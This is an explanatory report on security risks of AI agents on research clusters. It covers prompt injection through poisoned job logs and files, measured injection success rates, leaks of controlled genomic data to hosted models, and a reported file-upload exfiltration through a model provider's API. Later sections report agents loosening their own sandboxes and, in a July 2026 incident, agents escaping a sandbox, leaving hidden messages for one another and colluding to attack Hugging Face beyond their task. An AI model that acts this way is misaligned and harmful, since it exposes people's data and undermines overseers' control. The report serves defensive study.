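An agent's work can be labelled, as it sometimes is on code hosting sites. Claude Code adds a line to its commits naming itself as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used that line to collect nearly 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people. If the line is missing, other clues may remain. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 73 words, compared with ten for people's messages in the same projects. Commands on a cluster offer weaker clues. For example, agents at Harvard rarely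 opened an interactive text editor, but ordinary scripts don't open one either.

Some designers deliberately keep agents under their users' identities. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows in which every agent runs under its user's account and has no privilege the user lacks. The scheduler and the audit records treat the agent's jobs as the user's own. This makes it clear who must answer for the work and whose allocation it uses, but it does not help an investigator reconstruct how a leak happened.

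Zheng and colleagues argue that clusters should treat agents as a separate kind of user, with their own interfaces and policies. A centre could then give an agent less access than its owner has, or suspend the agent after a leak without locking out the researcher. Lentner raises the same possibility but does not specify how centres would make the change. This separation would be hard to enforce because agents use the same shell, files and scheduler commands as people. A user could start an unregistered agent under her own account, and the centre would again have to infer that the agent was there.

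Separate accounts could show that an agent had read a file, but not whether it was following its user's request or instructions in another file.

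## An agent redirected by text in a job log

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it cannot always separate the instructions from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The injection is indirect when the planted text reaches the model through a file, web page or tool instead of the user's message. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as a type of indirect injection.

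Such an attack on a cluster produces the hijacked authorised agent that Li describes. The agent leaves its assigned task but stays within the permissions of the user's account and its own tool settings, so the attacker does not need to steal a credential or bypass a file permission.

### One poisoned log, step by step

In the attack version of Li's example, text planted in the failed job's log redirects the agent from project A to project B. The normal operation of a Slurm cluster suggests what could happen next.

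Suppose a researcher belongs to both projects, and project B holds unpublished data. One of her collaborators in project A wants that data but has no access to B. He can influence the contents of a data file that project A's jobs process. When a job fails, the program prints part of this file in its error message, so his text ends up in the log among the real errors.

The researcher asks her agent why the job failed. The operating system starts the agent under her account. The agent queries Slurm, which returns the job's exit code and resource use. The agent then opens the log. The operating system confirms that her account has permission to read it and, if the centre audits file access, records the account, program, file and time. The agent's tool sends the log to the model provider, and a network monitor records an encrypted connection to an approved address.

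The planted text looks like part of the diagnosis and refers to files in project B, so the model proposes opening them. This happens on the provider's computers, and the cluster keeps no record of it. The agent's transcript may contain both the log and the command that followed, but it does not show that the log caused the command.

The operating system lets the agent open project B's files because the researcher belongs to B. An audit record would show a member of B reading B's data, which she might do every week. The agent's next message to the provider includes what it has read. The network monitor records another encrypted message to the same address, perhaps slightly larger than the last.

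The data has left the cluster through the model API, but the collaborator doesn't have it yet. He needs the agent to put it somewhere he can read it, such as a summary file in project A's shared folder. The researcher has permission to write there, so the operating system allows this step too, and the collaborator can later open the file as a member of A. This copy stays inside the cluster, so a monitor at the cluster's edge would not record it.

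The planted text might also tell the agent to submit a job. Slurm would check that the account may use the requested machines and that the group has computing time left. It would then record the job as an ordinary one under the researcher's name.

Finally, the agent reports that the original job ran out of memory and offers a corrected script. The diagnosis is right, so she has little reason to look further.

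All of these records are accurate, but they describe accounts, files, jobs and connections. The agent's actions were a violation only because the researcher had not asked for them, and none of the three systems stores her request. An investigator might notice that the agent opened B's files a minute after opening A's log, but could not tell whether that was wrong without asking the researcher what she had wanted.

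### Who could plant the text

Li assumes that the user starts the agent for a legitimate task, that its access is set up correctly, and that the scheduler and any monitoring software are trustworthy. The attacker can work only through content that reaches the agent, and Li sorts the possible footholds into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker can do | Examples on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Write or influence a scientific file that the agent will read | Simulation log, metadata field, README, result file |
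| C2 | Influence output connected with the scheduler | A job's output and error messages, accounting notes |
| C3 | Control a tool's description or output | Build helper, file converter, MCP tool server |
| C4 | Write to shared storage or shared space on a node | Scratch directory, cache, collaboration folder |
| C5 | Control or hijack another agent | Message between agents, intermediate file |

An attacker needs a foothold, which limits the threat. A job's log normally belongs to the person who submitted the job, and a stranger on a well-run cluster cannot write to it. Lincoln Laboratory's rule that users share files only through approved project groups would also remove many C4 footholds. But it would not stop a member of the same project, or text that arrives inside a downloaded file. At Harvard, more than three-quarters of agent users fetched something from outside the cluster, so an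 attacker may not need an account on the cluster.

Some footholds would be dangerous even without an agent. A collaborator who can edit project A's scripts can wait for the researcher to run one, because the altered script would have her access to project B. Agents create a new risk mainly where an attacker can write data but not code. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction in the header of a FITS file, a standard format for astronomical images. A conventional analysis program would treat the instruction as a string of characters, while an agent might carry it out.

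People plant such text where agents will find it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 43 real attacks found on GitHub. Li's paper, however, describes no recorded attack of this kind on a research cluster.

### Five attack surfaces

Li also identifies five attack surfaces, which describe where planted text enters scientific work and what a redirected agent can then affect.

Text in shared storage persists from one job to the next, so an attacker can leave a poisoned README or cache file weeks before an agent reads it. Li and colleagues add that an attacker could also use the temporary directory of a compute node that runs several users' jobs at once. Centres that give each node to one user at a time, as Lincoln does, largely remove that opportunity.

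Scheduler output is difficult to defend because an agent needs the evidence in the log to repair the job. An agent reading the log probably also has access to scheduler commands. If planted text redirects it, the agent could use up a group's computing time by repeatedly submitting jobs.

A tool's description can influence an agent before the tool runs, because models choose tools partly by reading their descriptions. Li cites an experiment in which a crafted description steered an agent towards the attacker's tool. On a cluster, a description might come from a software module or an MCP server. Checking only a tool's code would therefore miss part of the risk.

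An attacker can gain much more from planted text when the user belongs to several projects, as researchers often do. An agent working on one project may be able to read all the others.

Cooperating agents can divide a leak into steps that look harmless. One agent writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends text to an approved model service. A reviewer who checks each agent's log separately may find nothing wrong.

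### What the existing controls miss

Li compares the established defences with the information needed to recognise a hijacked agent.

| Control | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether an action began with her request or with planted text |
| File permissions and network zones | Which resources the account may use | Whether the current task needs them |
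| Scheduler accounts and quotas | How much the account used | Whether the user wanted that use |
| Separation between users | That one user cannot interfere with another | Redirection within one user's session |
| File and network auditing, data-loss prevention | Data movement on the channels it covers | Disclosure through an approved channel, such as the model API |
| Logs of an agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether it was following its task or planted text |

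Data-loss prevention software looks for sensitive material leaving an organisation. The agent's action log comes closest to filling the gap, but it needs to be accompanied by a record of the task. Li argues that nobody can reconstruct the user's intent after an incident unless the agent's software recorded it and linked it to later actions.

The comparison accurately describes what each control is designed to check, but it is weaker as a prediction that nobody would notice an attack. If a researcher had not opened project B for a year and her account suddenly read all of it, the reads would stand out in an audit log even though each one was permitted. Li and colleagues argue that conventional analysis of user behaviour would struggle to detect a hijacked agent because its actions resemble its normal work. This is plausible if the agent reads a few files, but less so if it reads a whole archive.

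### How often agents follow planted text

Li's position paper reports no success rates, so the evidence has to come from other settings. The closest is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested debugging agents on logs and error reports from Amazon's cloud services. Shah planted commands in 32 items, added ten harmless items for comparison, and ran each five times with eight models. The test software intercepted the agents' commands instead of running them.

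Results varied widely between models. When the agent's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, compared with 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.5% for GPT-4o, 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Disguising the attack also made a difference. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but followed another, written as a routine repair procedure, in all five.

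Detecting an attack did not always prevent a model from issuing dangerous commands. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 71.9% of trials but still issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4%. It issued none when the logs were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attacked trials and 18% of trials with harmless logs, so its behaviour under attack may reflect a general readiness to intervene.

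Microsoft's filter that scans incoming text for attacks detected one of the 32 planted texts, and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Shah thinks timestamps and error codes make a planted command look like normal operational text.

Newer models resist prompt injection better in their developers' tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that resistance to indirect injection had risen from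 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI ran these tests with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained the model with a similar method, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often.

The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Shah's figure for the same model, 8.8%, falls between these results.

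The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 family, indirect attacks succeeded least often against the small model Luna, at 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But when *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed the 43 attacks from GitHub against five recent models, Luna was the only one that complied, in eight cases. Each model faced each attack once, with simulated tools. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 cases, so some of the apparent resistance was also unhelpful.

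### How far the rates apply to clusters

Agents on a cluster work mainly through a command shell. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with shell access on 40 tasks, such as debugging and file management, with instructions planted in files, file names and terminal output. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. For GPT-5 the figure was 26.3%, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. This supports the part of the scenario where the researcher receives a correct diagnosis and suspects nothing. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job, and no model refused outright in more than 1% of attacked runs.

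These rates depend heavily on the software around the model. The main tests used a simple research agent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful combinations of task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, products that researchers use, only 22.4% succeeded again. None of the repeated attacks was aimed at stealing data, so the reduction may not apply to exfiltration.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents in poisoned code repositories and found that requests to run the tests produced the most successful attacks and the fewest warnings to the user. Rerunning a failed program is a normal part of debugging on a cluster.

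Attacks could succeed less often on a cluster than in published tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also concealed it. Competitors saw the conversation in advance and could revise their text after watching the agent respond, but someone who plants text in a log usually can't do either. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

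Other features could raise the rate. Reading a second project's folder looks more innocent than uploading a private key, so a model may be less likely to refuse. Text on shared storage can also reach many agents. If 1,000 sessions read the same text and each had an independent 0.2% chance of following it, the chance that at least one would follow it is about 86%. Real sessions are not independent, because a text that fails against a model once will often fail again, but a low rate per attempt does not guarantee a low risk for a whole cluster.

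Running an open model on the cluster keeps research data away from an outside provider, but some open models are much easier to redirect. In Shah's test, Llama 3.3 70B had by far the worst result, while Kimi K2.5, a newer open model, issued the planted command in 11.9% of trials. A centre that changes models to protect confidentiality should also test the new model's resistance to prompt injection.

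Li plans to measure the problem directly with a benchmark called TaskBound. It would give agents realistic work involving Slurm, project folders and scientific data, with a written policy for each task and an automatic check for violations. It would measure whether the agent finished its work, whether planted text redirected it, and whether a defence helped without making the agent useless. TaskBound does not appear to have any published results as of November 2026, so there is no measured success rate for the job-log attack on a Slurm cluster. The other tests suggest that some agents would follow the text, and that the newest models would do so much less often than the models of 2024 and 2025.

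### Limiting authority to the task

Li proposes that the agent's software should distinguish the resources a task needs from everything the user's account can reach. For the failed job, the researcher or the software might list project A's folder, the job's record in Slurm and permission to submit one test job. The software would compare each proposed action with this list before carrying it out. The model could still follow the planted text, but the software would block its request to open project B or send it to the researcher for a decision.

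This kind of limit has to cover reading. Shah found that telling agents to investigate without applying fixes reduced the rate of planted commands to 30.0% for Llama and to 1.9% or less for every other model. But an agent can obey that instruction and still open project B's files, since reading them looks like investigation. Shah also suggests a policy that approves reads automatically and asks a person about changes. That would prevent most damage to a system but allow the central step of the job-log attack.

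Asking the researcher only when the agent tries to access files outside project A should produce far fewer interruptions than asking about every command. It would also let the researcher approve access to B when the agent has a good reason for it, such as needing a software library stored there. The question needs to include the file's name and what prompted the request, because a researcher who sees only "read file to continue diagnosis" will probably agree.

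Deciding where to enforce the limit is harder. A check inside the agent's software can inspect the text of a command, but a script it runs may open files that aren't named in the command. Agents at Harvard also loosened their own sandboxes when these got in the way. Li leaves open whether the agent's software, the scheduler, the file system or a separate monitor should enforce the policy. AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built, is a separate monitor.

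### Labelling where text came from

Li also proposes that the agent's software attach a provenance label to each piece of text. The label records whether the text came from the user, a file, a tool or another agent, and how far to trust it. In the job-log case, the software would label the researcher's question as trusted and the log as untrusted.

One way to use the labels is to show them to the model. Nguyen and colleagues wrapped each piece of incoming text in markers that named its source, which lowered the success rate of a set of attacks from 58.2% to 25.7%. A plain instruction not to obey commands found in files worked better, lowering the rate to 14.3%. Aalto Scientific Computing offers standing rules for users to give their agents, but these lack such an instruction, and adding one would be an easy improvement. The attacks tested did not include any aimed at stealing data. Both methods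 also rely on the model to act on the distinction between sources, and some models completed fewer tasks with them.

A stricter approach uses software outside the model to enforce the labels. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before passing it to a tool. Planted text cannot freely add steps to the plan, though it can still corrupt an answer.

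That protection can reduce how many tasks agents complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested cooperating agents on a benchmark called AssetOpsBench. Claude Fable 5 completed 88.4% of tasks without the defence and 67.0% when each agent used it. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell less, from 87.5% to 82.1%, and that drop was within the test's margin of error.

This approach may work poorly for debugging because the log has to influence what the agent does next. If an error message names a missing file, the agent needs to look for that file. A rule that untrusted text may never choose the next step would make the agent nearly useless. Combining labels with task limits would be more practical. Text from the log could then direct the agent to any file in project A, but only the researcher could send it to project B.

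Labels can also get lost when the agent writes a summary of the log to a file. Another agent that reads the file the next day may mistake the planted instruction for a colleague's ordinary notes. To prevent this, the label would have to stay with the text on the shared file system, and every agent that opened the file would have to respect it. Li lists as an open question whether labels developed for web and office agents will work with files and schedulers.

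## Research data sent to a hosted model

The job-log attack depends on someone planting text. But an honest researcher who asks an agent for help can also cause research data to leave a cluster in breach of the data's terms, even when all the software works as intended. In both cases, the data can leave through the model API.

### Debugging an analysis of genomic data

Suppose a researcher studies which genetic variants are more common in people with a certain disease. A US repository has approved her access to a controlled-access dataset, which holds volunteers' genetic and health records under code numbers instead of names. She keeps a copy on her university's cluster. One of her analyses crashes, and she asks an agent that uses a hosted model to fix it.

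The agent first reads her script and its settings. These contain no participant data, so sending them to the provider reveals little beyond the dataset's name in a file path. The agent then opens the error log. The program stopped at a line it could not interpret and, like much scientific software, printed that line in full. The log now contains one participant's code number, age, diagnosis and genotypes, and the agent's tool sends them to the provider with the rest of the message.

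To see whether other lines have the same fault, the agent prints the first 20 lines of the input file, which sends 20 people's records to the provider. It finds that one clinic used decimal commas where the others used points, corrects the script and runs the analysis again. It then reads the output to check that the numbers look sensible, so the provider also receives an unpublished table of results. If the tool resends the whole conversation with every request, as Claude Science does, it sends the participants' records again at each later step.

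The researcher never typed or pasted any of this. Aalto Scientific Computing says a coding agent is like an ordinary chatbot, except that "you do not control what is sent" to the model. Approving each step might not have helped her, because printing a few lines of a file is a normal part of debugging. Aalto also warns that isolating the agent does not make sensitive data safe to send to a provider. A sandbox can hide other projects, but the agent still needs access to the files it is working on.

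### What the data's terms allow

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs several repositories that hold controlled-access data. Its notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (28 March 2025) reminds researchers that entering this data into public generative AI tools through prompts violates the agreement they signed. Under the agreement's Non-Transferability provision, researchers may not pass the data, or anything derived from it, to a person or organisation not named in their access request without NIH's written approval.

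The tool therefore caused a breach when it sent the error log during the debugging session, unless the request covered the provider. This applies whether the provider trains its models on the text or deletes it the same day, because the provision concerns who receives the data.

NIH gives "third party tools" as an example of public tools but does not define "public" in the notice. Arguing that a model is not public because a university uses it under a private contract would be a weak defence, since the ban on unidentified recipients applies to any organisation.

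NIH (2024) requires everyone who holds controlled-access data to protect it according to NIST SP 800-171, a set of safeguards for sensitive government information held outside government. Researchers abroad who cannot follow that standard may use the international standards ISO 27001 and 27002. Researchers may use a third-party system or cloud provider, but they should supply an attestation that the system complies.

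These requirements took effect on 25 January 2025, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. They were new to many universities. CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres, says the standard had mainly applied to universities with contracts from the Department of Defense or NASA.

An ordinary cloud contract may not meet the standard. *Research Data*, guidance from Washington University in St. Louis, excludes NIH controlled-access data from the university's Box, Azure, Amazon and Google cloud environments because those environments do not comply with it.

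For this kind of data, a transfer to a hosted model could be lawful if NIH had approved the provider as a recipient and the provider's system met the security standard. A contract could then bind the provider to the data's terms. A contract between the university and the provider is not enough by itself, because the university cannot waive NIH's restrictions. In December 2025, NIH also asked for public comment on a single policy for controlled-access data, so the rules may change (NIH, 2025).

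A contract can help more when the institution itself has authority to share the data. Under HIPAA, a hospital may let an outside company process patient records if the company signs a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers services under such agreements, though its newest models are available under them only in certain configurations. The university can usually decide which services are acceptable for a research group's own unpublished results.

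Some institutions have approved particular services for particular data, sometimes only for particular staff. NIH scientists can use an internal chatbot called CHIRP for unpublished work and de-identified clinical data but not for personally identifying information, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Generative AI Resources Available to NIH Researchers*. At Berkeley Lab, staff approved to handle controlled government information can use Google's Gemini with it inside a dedicated programme. Other sensitive uses, such as export-controlled work, need separate permission.

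UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on about half a million British volunteers. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from feeding participant-level data, directly or indirectly, into a publicly available generative model. The ban also covers inadvertent disclosure, and the researcher is legally responsible for complying.

UK Biobank's wording refers to data being "incorporated into" a model, so a contract that bars the provider from training on the data might address more of UK Biobank's concern than of NIH's. Relying on that reading without asking UK Biobank would be unwise, because the researcher's transfer agreement also applies.

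In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering participants' records on a Chinese consumer website. It traced the records to exports from its cloud platform, in two of three cases by people using an approved colleague's account (UK Biobank, 2026). It closed the platform until it can check what researchers take out. Its oversight committee also recommended removing datasets that researchers had already downloaded to their own systems, and UK Biobank is now trying to do so. Downloading was the normal way to get access before the platform opened in 2020. Until these copies are removed, an agent on a university cluster may find one in an old project folder.

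### How long providers keep the text

Providers keep prompts and replies for a time, mainly to detect misuse. Some business customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store this text after processing the request. The main terms in 2026 are listed below.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety |
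| OpenAI API, zero retention | No prompts or replies | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's Fable models, standard terms | Prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic, zero retention on eligible models | Safety classifier results; text only for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Varies |
| Claude Code sessions in an organisation's compliance records | Transcripts of sessions on users' machines | Six years by default |

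Zero retention requires the provider's approval, as OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their terms. A researcher therefore cannot assume that her university's account has it.

In 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and made zero retention unavailable for them. This also applied to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, said the company would keep zero retention for eligible customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal.

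Two weeks later, Anthropic was backing away from its requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). The change was less immediate than that headline suggests. Anthropic's terms still place Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 under standard retention. In those terms, Anthropic promises to phase in a new arrangement from autumn 2026, with an option for customers to store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

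A researcher who signs in with a personal account may lose protections that her university has negotiated. Aalto warns its users that Anthropic may keep Claude queries for up to five years, compared with 30 days under the business terms. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* bars personal accounts and API keys for work on the cluster and holds users responsible if their agents breach a data use agreement.

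A shorter retention period reduces the time in which an intruder at the provider could obtain the text or a court could order its disclosure. If sending the text to the provider was itself a breach, deleting it sooner does not undo that breach.

Zero retention also makes it harder to investigate what an agent sent. Transcripts can help a university do this, and Anthropic's compliance service can supply them for sessions on users' own machines, but not for sessions with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A centre that chooses zero retention would therefore need its own protected record of what agents send.

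### Files sent to an attacker's account

In the debugging session, the provider receives data even though nobody meant to steal it. An attacker who hijacks an agent can deliberately use the provider's own services to send the data to himself.

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers first found a way to do this with Claude Code in October 2025. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that it also worked in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's new desktop agent for office tasks. Cowork ran commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folder the user had chosen. Its network filter let the agent contact only the addresses on an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork can't work without it.

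Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. According to Anthropic, the sandbox worked perfectly. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on its approved list.

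PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw in Claude Code without fixing it and had told users not to give the agent access to sensitive files. By mid-January, Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The eventual fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own access token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic could not have made this check on its servers, because a Cowork request looks the same there as any other customer's.

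InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) draws the general lesson that allowing an address gives access to every function behind it. A model provider's address may accept file uploads as well as prompts, and it serves many customers besides the university. If a centre allows the address without checking which account is being used, it also allows transfers to other customers' accounts.

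The published accounts describe demonstrations on desktop computers and give no success rate, so they do not show how often the attack would work on a cluster. But an agent on a cluster can have everything the attack relied on: files it can read, untrusted text and a permitted connection to the provider.

### Why network monitors miss the transfer

Because the traffic is encrypted, a network monitor could log an ordinary prompt, a prompt containing patient records and an upload to an attacker's account all as connections to the same approved address.

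Li and colleagues point out that this channel also has high bandwidth. A centre could force the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, as Anthropic did inside Cowork. The centre would then also have to protect readable copies of its users' conversations, including any passwords in them.

Decryption would expose an unfamiliar API key, but it would not settle whether the agent's task required the line of genotypes in a prompt.

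### How much fits in a request

A centre can limit how much data an agent sends, even without decrypting its traffic. This protects large datasets better than small ones.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table below assumes 4 bytes per token, no compression, and requests of 200,000 tokens filled entirely with new data, so each request carries about 800 kB. The times assume one request per command, at the median of 3.53 commands a minute that Zheng and colleagues measured for agents at Harvard.

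| What leaves the cluster | Size | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private SSH key | 400 bytes | 1 | Seconds |
| A table of 10,000 participants, 80 bytes each | 800 kB | 1 | Seconds |
| A collection of files | 1 GB | 1,250 | About 6 hours |
| A large dataset | 1 TB | 1,250,000 | About 8 months |

These figures are rough because they assume four bytes per token, a common estimate for English prose. Numbers and random characters usually need more tokens, so a request would hold less genomic data than the table shows. Some newer models accept much longer requests. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party listing, gives that model a limit of 1,050,000 tokens. A request of that length would carry about 4.2 MB, so a gigabyte would need about 240 requests, or a little over an hour at the same pace. The calculation covers only text sent as prompts. File services like the one in the Cowork attack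 accept larger items, so an upload could need far fewer requests.

If a centre limits each agent to sending 100 MB a day, one agent would need more than 27 years to send a terabyte and ten days to send a gigabyte, which gives staff time to notice. The limit would still allow an agent to send 250,000 private keys a day, the whole table of participants, or a short summary of the group's most valuable findings.

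The limit would also obstruct legitimate work. An agent near the end of a long session may resend 800 kB of conversation at every step. At the Harvard pace, it would use up its 100 MB in about 35 minutes. Without a limit, it would send a gigabyte in six hours, most of it text the provider already had. Total volume is therefore not enough to tell a long debugging session from the theft of a gigabyte.

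A higher limit would interrupt fewer researchers and still slow the copying of a terabyte. But an attacker could divide the work among several hijacked agents. Ten agents, each limited to 100 MB a day, could together send a gigabyte a day, so a centre would also need to watch the total across accounts. In AEGIS, Li and colleagues combine a limit on outgoing data with limits on which files an agent may read. Keys need the limits on reading, because they are small enough to pass under any workable volume limit.

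### Running the model locally

A centre can avoid sending text to a provider by running an open model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. Some agent tools let the user replace the provider's address with another, as Aalto explains in its instructions. In the genomic example, the error log would then go from one university machine to another, and no outside company would receive it.

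A model reached through a university address may not run on the university's own machines. Aalto offers its researchers access to models through Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as through its own gateway. It is also testing a set-up that keeps agents' requests in Azure's European data centres, but still advises users to work only with public or synthetic data. Researchers need to know which machines process their prompts before they rely on such a service for restricted data.

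Processing data locally still leaves some duties under the data's terms. The cluster has to meet NIH's security standard, and the people who run the model server should not be able to read data they are not approved to see. If the server logs prompts, it collects text from many projects in one place, outside the file permissions that normally separate them. A centre should switch off prompt logging or protect the logs as strictly as the most sensitive data in them.

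A local model trained on restricted data is also restricted. NIH treats the model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned), as derived data. Researchers may share it only with approved collaborators and must delete it when the project closes, unless they renew. UK Biobank likewise forbids sharing a trained model that could reproduce participants' records. Debugging a script with an existing open model avoids this problem because the model's parameters do not change.

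Some secure facilities don't permit even that. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked health data, currently forbids them to bring any pre-trained model into its secure environment. A researcher there would have to debug without an agent or reproduce the fault outside with synthetic data. That would work well for the decimal comma, since she could put the same error into a synthetic file. It would help less when nobody knows which feature of the real data caused the crash.

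Shah's tests showed that some open models are also easier to hijack. A hijacked agent could still copy files to a shared folder, upload them to a code repository or pass them to a tool that runs elsewhere. Anthropic notes that a remote tool can change its behaviour after a user has approved it.

In an Anthropic security test in February 2026, a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The theft did not use the model API, so a local model that followed the prompt would also have exposed the credentials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections could have stopped the theft, because the instruction came from the user.

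A local model does make strict network limits easier to apply, because the agent no longer needs an outside connection to reach the model. A centre could run it on compute nodes with no internet access. The agent in the February test would then have had no direct way to send the credentials out. But if it could still submit jobs or write to a shared folder, it could have left the credentials for a program on another node with internet access.

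## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to try to do better on the test.

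OpenAI's agents exceeded their task unprompted; no outsider had stolen a login or planted instructions for them to find. Some agents on Harvard's cluster apparently did the same when they loosened their own sandboxes, but this time the result was a confirmed theft of private data and credentials. One way the agents got in was through a file in HDF5, a format that scientists commonly use for large numerical datasets.

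### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks it to build a working attack. As proof, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a string of text hidden in the target system.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the standing instructions or the second, reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products.

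The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model of similar size, which carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist with difficult tasks and cooperate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. An agent assigned one of these had a large budget for reasoning, a strong tendency to keep going and perhaps no legitimate way to succeed. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

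Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal Artifactory server, a package repository that fetched packages from outside. A computing centre that closes its compute nodes to the internet might well offer a similar service, since researchers need packages too.

### Out through the package repository

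Agents had misused this repository since the spring. In May, agents in training runs left notes for one another on it, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their activity made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the credential the sandboxes had shared, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

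Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt repository. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages in the repository, by creating folders whose names contained the text. This required only the permissions they needed to install packages.

At first, the agents could load web pages but could not submit forms or send data, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction that outside researchers published in September. But the address in a page request can contain text, and the agents chained public web services together until they could send data and run code outside their environment. Restricting agents to reading from the web is therefore weak protection against exfiltration.

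They also took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, was running without requiring a login. It gave them a base outside OpenAI's network from which to attack other systems.

METR, which tests AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

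The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, about 6% if the total was 20,000 and less if it was higher. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

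### In through a dataset

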